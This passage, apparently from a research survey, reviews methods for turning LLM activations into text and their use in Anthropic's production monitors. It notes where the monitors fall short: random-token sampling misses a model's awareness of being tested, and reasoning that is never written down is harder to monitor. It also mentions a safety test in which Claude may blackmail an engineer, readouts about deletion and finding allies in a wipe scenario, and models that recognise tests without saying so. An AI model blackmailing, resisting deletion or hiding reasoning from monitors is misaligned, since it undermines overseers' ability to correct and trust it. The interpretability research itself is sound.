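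The net score was 0.17 for bugs that the evaluation classes as categorical, with 0.40 for those involving crashes, and 0.00 for bugs that concern a value. The false-alarm rate on the clean twins was 0.5%. The lens identified some of the crashes, so this low rate is not simply the result of never mentioning bugs. At least for bugs, the lens misses many problems but rarely reports one that isn't there. The test does not show whether the frozen reconstructor is responsible for these results, because it did not include a jointly trained lens for comparison.

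The oracle lens did poorly on the riddles from the previous section. Gong and colleagues tested it on all of them at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, allowing ten phrases per riddle. The hidden concept's name appeared in those phrases for 2.17% of the riddles, and a phrase matched the name exactly for 0.38%. Concept Lens also did poorly at this layer, where few of the names are readable yet. Its R-lens version led the oracle lens by only about 15 riddles, too few to rank the methods. A correct paraphrase, such as "light cannot escape it" for a black hole, would also count as a miss. The oracle lens took 5.1 seconds to read one layer, slightly longer than Concept Lens took to read 52 layers.

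### Phrases without a trained generator

Concept Lens can return descriptions as well as names because its search completes whatever opening tokens the J-lens or R-lens provides. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about ages, one with a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but the readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the consistent one. For two counting problems with the answer 6, Qwen3-14B's readouts pointed to combinations in one and permutations in the other. These distinctions are useful because they can't be seen from the answers alone. However, the search reads the prompt, where the contradiction is visible, and a few chosen pairs can't show how often the readout would report a contradiction that the model had missed.

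Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need even less preparation. They insert the activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, much as Pal and colleagues transplanted states into a fixed prompt to predict upcoming tokens. The model then generates a description of any length, with no reconstructor or scoring step. Gong and colleagues cite later work on Patchscopes in which familiar word associations overrode what the activation represented. If a text described blue bananas, for instance, the model might still answer "yellow". They also cite experiments on related tasks in which a model detected inserted concepts unreliably, with results that varied with the layer, the strength of the insertion and the wording of the prompt.

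## Training a model to describe activations in sentences

Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation in place of a word, which the model has not been trained to interpret. It could be trained to do so, but only if the trainers can tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

LatentQA, a 2024 method by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The correct answers come from system prompts, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. If the system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, for example, the trainers record activations from the conversation, insert them into the copy, and train it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The trained copy is a verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in free text.

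Early verbalizers each learned one narrow task, such as describing system prompts or a chatbot's beliefs about its user. Three newer designs are meant to read activations of any kind, and they differ mainly in what counts as a good reading during training.

### Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) keeps LatentQA's question-and-answer format and widens the training. Its design is separate from the oracle lens, despite the similar names.

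The user records one or more activations from the target model and writes a prompt with a placeholder for each, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target, runs the prompt through its first two layers as usual. At each placeholder, the method then adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own hidden state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

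The rescaling makes the added vector v as long as the state h it is added to. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the method adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). The same oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, whatever their size. LatentQA replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's own states at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

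Training raises the probability of the correct answer on about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The original text |
| Answer a yes-or-no question, for instance about sentiment, truth or tense | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets |
| Answer a LatentQA question | 64,000 | The system prompt |

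The largest task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Half of its examples also directly train the oracle to do text inversion, recovering the input text from an activation instead of reporting something the model computed from that text. An oracle given the activations for an entire film review could reconstruct the review and judge its sentiment itself. To make this harder, Karvonen and colleagues supplied only one activation in two-thirds of the yes-or-no examples.

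The training takes little compute. It took about 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for Qwen3-8B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The main evaluation used models trained to keep a secret or give bad advice, and the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of its four tasks. A simpler test used seven classification datasets that the oracles had not been trained on, with questions such as what a news story is about or what language a text is in. The oracles did better than untrained models, which scored close to chance, though some of that gap may only reflect the untrained models' trouble with the prompt format. A harder test, PersonaQA, uses models that have learned invented biographies. The oracle sees activations from a sentence that contains only a person's name and has to give, say, the person's favourite food, so text inversion cannot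 supply the answer. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference there.

Adding the text-prediction task helped even when the total stayed at 400,000 training examples. A mixture that was 60% text prediction did better on most measures than one made up only of questions.

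Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated system prompt that a few activations are unlikely to contain. The oracle is still trained to answer them, so it does best by learning which answers are common or by giving answers vague enough to fit. None of the examples trains it to respond that it can't tell.

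Bauer and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write their replacement questions. Sonnet cuts a model's written reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Sonnet is only guessing that the activations contain the answers, so some of these questions may have the same flaw. The new questions alone raised the oracle's score on AObench, a set of tests whose scores are corrected for chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. The score rose to 0.435 when Bauer and colleagues also used activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text that the target model had written itself, and doubled the strength of the injection. On the part of AObench that measures how specific the answers are, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. But they call the gains in capability marginal, and their oracle still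 often gives made-up details.

The number of activations also matters. In one test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was given the full text and the same question. Many of an oracle's published scores come from longer stretches of activations, so it will probably do worse on a single hidden state than those scores suggest.

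### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's output covers only what the user thinks to ask about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need questions. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

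The verbalizer is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt, in which the activation, suitably scaled, takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after layer ℓ, the layer that the activation came from. It reads z, and a trained affine map turns its state at the last token into an estimate, ĥ(z). The quantity to minimise is the average squared error:

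L = average, over activations h and descriptions z, of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

To report the result, the team compares the error with the natural spread of the activations around their mean, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their rebuilt versions, the pair explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. Always guessing the mean would score zero. The team first rescales all activations to length one, so the score depends only on their direction.

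The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict h. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete word choices, and it receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. A KL penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Training updates both halves at every step, whereas the oracle lens freezes its reconstructor.

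Starting from plain copies of the target did not work, because the verbalizer had never seen an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The team therefore began with supervised training on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. After this training, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps produced a similar gain.

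Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. They checked the descriptions on five tests with known answers, such as user traits implied by the context. Scores improved over training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The autoencoders for the two Haiku models explained similar amounts of variance throughout training. The one for Opus 4.6 explained less, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests. The three runs had different budgets and target models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but variance explained is clearly a poor guide to which of two models has more informative descriptions. The tests also don't show that anyone needs the descriptions, since a model with the full text would probably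 do well on all of them.

A case from Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6 before its release shows the advantage of descriptions that don't depend on a question. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before anything in the message pointed to it. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An investigator using an oracle would have had to think of asking about Russian.

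Training takes far more compute than it does for an oracle. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B raised variance explained from 38% to 71% and took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or nearly 580 chip-hours. That total excludes the warm start, and is about six times the chip-hours used to train the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twice the size. Each reading then takes around 500 output tokens.

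Some of the autoencoder training may carry over to answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their Opus 4.6 verbalizers on LatentQA data, and these did better than Opus 4.6 given the same fine-tuning directly. But longer autoencoder training did not steadily improve the answers, and a model trained only to write out the text before an activation often did just as well and took less compute to train.

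### A good reconstruction from false statements

Because the two halves train together, they could develop a private code, as in the earlier example where "Tuesday" stands for something unrelated to days. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, and this reduction did not grow over training. Condensing the text or removing its contradictions caused a larger reduction, but those changes also remove information.

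These tests are good at catching codes that depend on exact wording, but worse at catching codes that misuse a word's meaning. If the pair used "Tuesday" to stand for some unrelated feature, a French translation would contain "mardi", and a reconstructor built from a multilingual model could probably decode that too.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the text used for the warm start and then trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. Irrelevant statements or a prevailing mood in the starting text had a limited effect. But when the starting text consisted entirely of implausible statements, 99.3% of the finished autoencoder's statements were implausible, even though it rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as a normal one.

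A description can therefore score high on reconstruction and still be almost entirely wrong. A normal autoencoder's text is plausible mostly because training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Reinforcement learning refines those guesses where that helps the reconstructor, but it puts little pressure on the rest to be correct. In some early runs without this warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish as variance explained went up.

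### Writing text that recreates the activation

Another way to interpret an activation is to look for text that produces it. Researchers usually search a large collection for the passages that most strongly activate a given direction, so they can find only what the collection contains. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead train a model, which they call a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), to write such passages.

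Its input is any direction v in the residual stream, injected with the same formula as in Activation Oracles. Its output is a short text x. To score the text, the trainers run it through the frozen target model, record the hidden state at each token, and take the best match:

s(v, x) = maximum, over tokens t, of cos(v, h_t(x))

Training starts with pairs of directions and texts, such as an activation and the words that led up to it. Reinforcement learning then raises the score directly, counting only the last 16 tokens of the text. Half of the directions are activations from web pages, and the rest come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features. Neither stage needs labels or a trained scorer, and anyone with the target model can rescore a finished text.

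For instance, one prompt refers to the state whose flag shows "the large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair'" and ends just before the state's name. Given the activation at the last word, the MAEM wrote a sentence about a "brown bear" that "is featured on the state flag of", although the word "bear" does not appear in the prompt.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM, for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, and compared it with other methods on activations from held-out passages. They subtracted the average activation from both the target activation and the text's activation before computing the cosine, because all activations share a large common part that would otherwise inflate every score. The last column below gives the squared cosine, which is the share of the target's squared length that a rescaled copy of the text's activation could account for.

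| Source of the text | Cosine with the target | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.80 | 64% |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.87 | 76% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.64 to 0.74 | 41% to 55% |
| Best passage in 10 million tokens | 0.60 | 36% |

In a related test, corpus search gained about 0.025 each time the collection doubled in size. At that rate, the collection would have to double eight times, to about 2.5 billion tokens, for search to match a single MAEM text. The MAEM's texts also read naturally, as measured by another language model, which assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages that produced the activations. The MAEM was trained only on English web pages, but it was also tested on 21 other kinds of text, made up of other languages, programming languages and kinds of mathematics. In 12 of them, it beat a search of 10 million tokens of the same kind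 of text.

The comparison with the autoencoder is less fair, because it scores both on the quantity that only the MAEM was trained to maximise. A description such as "a trivia sentence about a bear" may be accurate without putting the target model in the same state as the trivia sentence. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran tests in which the text only has to reveal the right concept. The first two rows of the next table use steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's output towards a concept. A judge model had to work out from eight texts which of ten concepts a vector stood for. In the other rows, one of the eight texts had to contain a concept that the prompt either left unstated or told the model to keep in mind.

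| Test | Items | MAEM | Autoencoder | J-lens | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for topics and kinds of text | 334 | 95.8% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 61.4% |
| Steering vectors for personality traits | 119 | 83.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| Passages that evoke a concept | 102 | 28.4% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Multi-hop questions | 92 | 50.0% | 81.5% | 20.7% | 31.5% |
| A topic in mind during a neutral sentence | 21 | 40.5% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

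The MAEM and the autoencoder are about equal on steering vectors, but the autoencoder is well ahead on multi-hop questions. Part of its lead comes from writing texts about four times as long as the MAEM's, which gives the right word more chances to appear. The J-lens was also at a disadvantage because it had only ten tokens in all, and pooling it over eight layers doubled its multi-hop score to 41.3%. A stricter version of the test used a judge to decide whether the texts named the concept, then subtracted the rate at which the judge accepted the wrong item's concept. Corpus search dropped to 12.0% on the multi-hop questions, so most of its apparent successes were luck. The autoencoder still led the MAEM on those questions, by 70.7% to 51.1%, but its lead on the evocative passages became too small to count.

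In the last row of the table, the MAEM named the topic in 57.1% of cases where the prompt just mentioned it and in 23.8% where the prompt told the model to focus on it. If the MAEM were reading what the model was focusing on, the second figure should be higher. The figures are rough because there were only 21 items, but they suggest that the MAEM picks up whatever the prompt makes prominent.

One of the MAEM's readings helps in judging whether the oracle lens's remark about deletion at an email's timestamp came from that lens's training text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried the MAEM on a similar transcript, in which emails announce that an AI assistant will be wiped. At the first colon of a timestamp, its description mentioned "the threat of imminent deletion", and at the second, finding allies. The J-lens listed "survival" and "allies" at the same two places. Because neither method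 uses a collection of an assistant's phrases, these results make it more likely that punctuation carries this kind of content, though they come from only two hand-picked positions in a different model.

The MAEM fails on some directions. Of 512 sparse autoencoder features not seen in training, about 11% stayed inactive on a typical batch of eight texts, and 6.5% stayed inactive on all 64. The failures are concentrated in rare features and in those that depend on position. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction doesn't contain enough information about the context such a feature needs. If so, autoencoders and oracles should do poorly on the same features, but nobody has checked this yet.

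The texts for a given feature also tend to resemble one another. When a language model described each feature from MAEM texts, its description matched only 38% of the held-out passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages. Searching real text is still better for finding the full range of things that a direction responds to.

### What each objective rewards

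On the flag prompt, each of the three designs can score highly without reporting what the user wants. The hidden state at the final "of" probably contains information about the bear, but also about the place name expected next and about "of" being a preposition in a sentence of trivia.

An Activation Oracle that answers "bear" to a question about the animal gets full credit even if it recovered the riddle from the activation and solved it. An autoencoder's score depends most on whatever changes the rebuilt vector most, which may well be the grammar and the genre. Naming the wrong animal lowers the score only slightly if the reconstructor maps both animals to similar vectors. The MAEM can get much of its score by ending on the same words as the prompt, as its text about the brown bear does.

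| Design | What earns reward | What training leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | The expected answer | Answers worked out from recovered text, and guesses where the activation holds no answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation | False statements that do not hurt the reconstruction |
| MAEM | Text that puts the target model in a similar state at one token | Leaving the important concept out, and writing the same kind of text every time |

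A tester can check a MAEM text, unlike the other outputs, simply by replacing a word and running the new sentence through the target model. If replacing "bear" with "eagle" doesn't lower the cosine, "bear" was there for some other reason, such as information about flags in the MAEM itself. The same kind of check on an autoencoder goes through the reconstructor, which may have errors of its own.

Like variance explained, cosine similarity gives little weight to small components of an activation. In Gurnee and colleagues' swaps, a component with at most 7% of the variance changed the answer. A text that missed a component with 7% of the variance but matched everything else would still have a cosine of √0.93, or about 0.96. That is higher than the MAEM's average, even for the best of 64 texts.

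### Use in Anthropic's production monitors

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that methods for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The work is urgent because the main alternative, reading what a model writes while it reasons, is becoming less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor has to get more information from the activations of a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

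The computation needed for each reading limits how much of a transcript such a monitor can cover. At 500 tokens per reading, describing every position in a 1,000-token reply would take half a million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered their autoencoders too slow to run on every token of a production training run, and impractical for reading all of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor built on that version would have to be run on only selected positions.

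Picking tokens at random can miss a lot. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and in some replies it writes that the situation looks like a test. The team read 50 random tokens from each reply with the autoencoder and flagged the reply if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged fewer replies than simply reading the text did. Even tokens right next to the model's remark had descriptions that didn't mention it.

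## Recovering the steps of unspoken reasoning

Lindsey's evidence that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down comes from Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) fine-tuned two much smaller models on elementary arithmetic problems. GPT-2 small, from 2019, solved 16.8% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 41.6% when it wrote out the steps. Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024, solved 30.1% when answering at once and 59.4% with the steps written out. Without written steps, the older model solved 40% as many problems as it did with them, and the newer model, which is also several times larger, solved 51% as many.

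In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of mathematics problems, this hurt performance much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. They conclude that writing out the steps reduces the model's need to hold intermediate results internally. If so, its hidden states should contain more intermediate results to read out when it answers directly.

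### What a correct readout contains

A phrase readout is correct if it names what one activation represents, but a readout of a chain must also give the order of the steps and show which steps each one depends on. It can therefore contain all the right words and still be wrong. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the results 21 and 42 and for the word "doubled". They replaced each one in turn and checked whether the answer, normally 49, changed as expected from the arithmetic.

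| Step | Depends on | Replacement | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 and 17 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| "doubled" | "* 2" in the prompt | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |
| 42 | 21 and "doubled" | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |

All three replacements made the predicted answer the model's first choice. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133, and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, so the later layers used the two results differently. If the model had worked out 42 without using 21, replacing 21 would have left the answer at 49.

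The model needs both 21 and "doubled" to get 42, but it could work them out in either order or at the same time. A correct readout is therefore a branching diagram rather than a plain list, because only some pairs of steps have a fixed order.

### Where steps go missing

In the arithmetic example, the steps appear in different layers at one token position, but in other tasks a step appears at an earlier position than the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for a single letter. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these two words reversed the model's choice. A tester who looked only at the position where the model writes its letter might miss the decision.

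Some steps don't appear as words in the J-lens. In the calculation above, 21 appears already computed, and replacing the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen where the J-lens can't read it. Replacing 7 had only a partial effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have merged "+ 7" into a single operation, as it merged "* 2" into "doubled", but no single token means "add seven".

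A model can also use a quantity that doesn't appear in the readout. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty token positions and the model answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65.

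### What "color", "Mars" and "red" prove

The J-lens readout for the Mars prompt shows "color" first, then "Mars" and then "red". "Color" comes from the prompt and specifies the kind of answer required. The model doesn't need it to work out that the planet is Mars, but "red" depends on both "color" and "Mars", so the three words aren't a chain of three steps even though they appear in sequence.

The order of appearance also depends partly on the lens, since the R-lens shows some concepts many layers earlier than the J-lens. In Claude Opus 4.5, the three results in the arithmetic example differed mainly in the layer at which each reached first place, so a concept that seems to arrive late may already have been present in earlier layers, ranked below a stronger one.

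Finding the steps in the right order doesn't show that each one depends on the one before. A model could have learned to associate the fourth planet directly with red, and recall "Mars" at the same time without using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game but doesn't affect it.

Swaps provide better evidence. On 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing the intermediate concept produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, these swaps took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer itself, which is evidence that the intermediate comes before the answer, as well as that the answer depends on it. When a swap fails, the model may have reached the answer by another route, or the lens vector may represent the concept poorly.

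Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order of the arithmetic steps using differences between average hidden states instead of J-lens vectors. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first result was some other number, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer only around layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100. The same edit for 42 worked around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. Replacing 21 at a later layer had no effect, presumably because the model had already doubled it. This is strong evidence for a chain of steps, but the tester has to know the steps beforehand, so the method can only confirm a readout obtained some other way.

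### Words that name a procedure

Even a complete list of intermediate results may not show how the model got from one to the next. The researchers who found the "what does it mean" tokens in Qwen3.6-27B looked for words that name the method itself. On every problem they tried that asked for the least common multiple (lcm) of two numbers, the J-lens showed "gcd", short for greatest common divisor. This fits a standard formula:

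lcm(a, b) = a × b / gcd(a, b)

The gcd of 27 and 90 is 9, and their product divided by the gcd is 2,430 / 9 = 270. If the model uses this formula, changing its internal gcd to 3 should change its answer to 2,430 / 3 = 810.

To test this, the researchers built a direction for each value of the gcd by averaging the hidden states over 20 prompts with that gcd and subtracting the overall average. When they replaced the direction for 9 with the direction for 3, the model answered 810. Working from the prime factors of 27 and 90 would not explain that answer.

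However, the J-lens direction for the word "gcd" had no causal effect. The word may appear only because texts about least common multiples often mention it. It was a useful clue to the method, but the evidence came from directions built in another way. The successful swap leaves some doubt too, because by the formula the gcd is also the product divided by the answer, so the edit might simply have tripled the answer. The researchers don't claim that the model uses only this method.

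Tests gave stronger support for two other kinds of token. The "what does it mean" tokens appear on ambiguous text, and when the researchers pushed the activations away from those tokens' directions, the model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explains the pun, but after the edit it listed the health benefits of eggs. On open-ended questions, a Chinese token for "most likely" often appears before the model offers several possible answers. Suppressing it made the model give only one answer much more often. Making the same edits with random directions had little effect in either test.

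Removing the "what does it mean" directions generally had no effect, and only pushing in the opposite direction worked. The researchers think this is because J-lens vectors are close but not identical to the directions the model uses, so removing one leaves part of the concept in place.

The researchers then built an automated search for more words of this kind. It applied the J-lens to 500 to 1,000 samples from each of a wide range of datasets and recorded every token that reached the top 20 between about layer 20 and layer 62 of the model's 64. A language model proposed candidates, filters removed words that were predictable from the surrounding text, and the researchers inspected the rest. They were disappointed that most of the common candidates were predictable and only a handful survived.

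They attribute how little the search found to the J-lens, which can show a procedure only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. Many of the words they did find are Chinese tokens for whole phrases, which supports this explanation. But the search would also have found little if models rarely represent their own methods as concepts. Rerunning it with vectors for phrases would help to distinguish the two explanations.

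### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning entirely in vectors. An ordinary model chooses a token at each position and takes it as the next input. Coconut, a design from 2024, instead uses the final hidden state directly as the next input. After a fixed number of these vectors (six in the tests below), the model writes its answer in text. CODI, from 2025, works the same way but passes each vector through a small neural network before feeding it back.

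Both designs learn from written solutions, which give testers a list of the intended steps. Coconut's training replaces the written steps gradually. Stage k replaces the first k steps with k × c vectors, where c is the number of vectors per step (*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, 2025). CODI trains one model both to write out the steps and to use latent vectors instead. In the latent mode, the model learns to match the hidden state that the written mode has just before the answer.

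Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models need these vectors by cutting the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers rarely changed, even when they removed all the latent vectors. Models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the same puzzles. A readout of the latent vectors on these puzzles would therefore describe something the answer doesn't depend on. The result also weakens an earlier claim that Coconut solves such puzzles by exploring several paths in parallel with its vectors.

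On arithmetic problems, cutting the reasoning short did change the answers. The vectors may still add little, because in models trained to answer both with and without them, using them changed accuracy by −2.4 to +5.9 percentage points.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the steps by applying the logit lens to each latent vector and keeping the top ten tokens. They then searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known solution, requiring each step's inputs to come before its result. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the tokens decoded from Coconut's vectors, 30 appears first, then 40, then 70.

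The search found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. For solutions borrowed from other problems, the rate was 2% to 8%, so the top-ten lists rarely contain a complete solution by chance. For these figures, the search could take inputs from the question. When it could not, the rate of complete solutions fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, which means their vectors mostly contain results and not the numbers that produced them. The search also ignores operations such as plus and times, because the vectors rarely contain them.

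The vectors also encoded a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, but they encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. Finding the expected steps therefore doesn't show that the model followed them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the top number in each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If 30 came from 10 × 3, then changing 3 crosswords to 6 in the question should change the 30 to 60. With Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a verified solution for 93% of correctly answered problems when at least one of three changes per step had to work, and for 67% when all three had to work. The rate was up to 62 points lower on wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower when Coconut used the larger Llama model.

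The second method tests whether a step depends on the question, but not whether later steps depend on that step. The model could compute 70 without using the 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the solutions they recover, and they warn that decoding may work only because the training included written solutions.

### When the intended steps are the wrong answer key

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a small CODI model uses its intermediate results. In their task, the model starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies by the next and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

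s₁ = x₁

s_t = (s_(t−1) × x_t + 1) mod 50

With the inputs 4, 6 and 9, the intermediate s₂ is 25 and the answer, s₃, is 26. The logit lens could read s₂ at all six latent positions. Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong x₂ and copied in hidden states from a correct run, one position at a time. Copying after the second layer at the marker just before the latent vectors restored every answer. In the earlier layers, copying at the first latent position restored about 80% of answers, and copying at the second restored about 70%. Copying at later positions restored none.

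The model can use the later positions too. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one of the latent positions, any of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. The model evidently keeps several copies of s₂, and correcting a late one has no effect while the answer position can still read wrong copies at other positions.

With three steps, both intermediate results were readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were, but the lens may not be the cause. Taking the remainder after dividing by 50 can lose information. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 gives 31 whether the previous number was 3 or 8. Early results often stop affecting the answer, so the model can take shortcuts. When Liang and Pan used prime numbers instead of 50, multiplying by anything except zero no longer lost information. Accuracy then dropped, and the intermediate results became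 harder to read or disappeared.

The written training solution for this task lists every step, but the model does not carry out all of them. Marking a readout against that solution would penalise it for correctly leaving out the steps the model skipped.

According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), the vectors in Coconut and CODI can become nearly alike as their number grows. A method called SIM-CoT counters this by adding a decoder during training that ties each vector to one written step. This should make the vectors easier to read, but a vector can contain a step that the model does not use later.

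Researchers know less about looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Each pass produces a hidden state that a lens can read. Liang and Pan cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found inconsistencies when probing such models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the study looked for intermediate results, not whole solutions. If a looped model learned without written steps, testers have no list of intended steps to check the readings against, but they could still change a number in the question and see which readings change.

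## Building tests whose right answer is known

For Coconut and CODI, testers could at least look for the steps in the written solutions, although the models skipped some of them. Most hidden states don't come with even an imperfect list of their contents. The model's text may include only a small part of what the model represented. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the rest, because the question changes the input. The answer then describes a new set of activations, and the model may be wrong about the old ones.

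Two signs that a model knows it is being tested can change in opposite directions from one model to the next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. If a lens found signs of this awareness in 20% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, neither measure would show whether the lens was right.

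Testers therefore have to create cases where they know the right answer. They can write prompts that require a known intermediate step, build a network from a known program, train a secret into an ordinary model, or have investigators audit a model that someone has deliberately misaligned. Networks built from known programs provide the most certain answers but least resemble the models people use.

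### Prompts that require a known step

Most of the lens scores reported so far come from questions like the one about Mars. The question's logic determines what the intermediate should be, but only for a model that answers correctly. A model that answers "blue" may never have identified Mars. Ayonrinde and Lindsey fitted the weights of the J++ lens using only questions that the model had answered correctly.

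A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model represented the expected intermediate concept, because it may have memorised the answer or guessed it from a few plausible ones. It may also represent the concept under another name, such as "the Red Planet" for Mars. So when a lens misses the expected concept, the problem may be in the lens or in the question.

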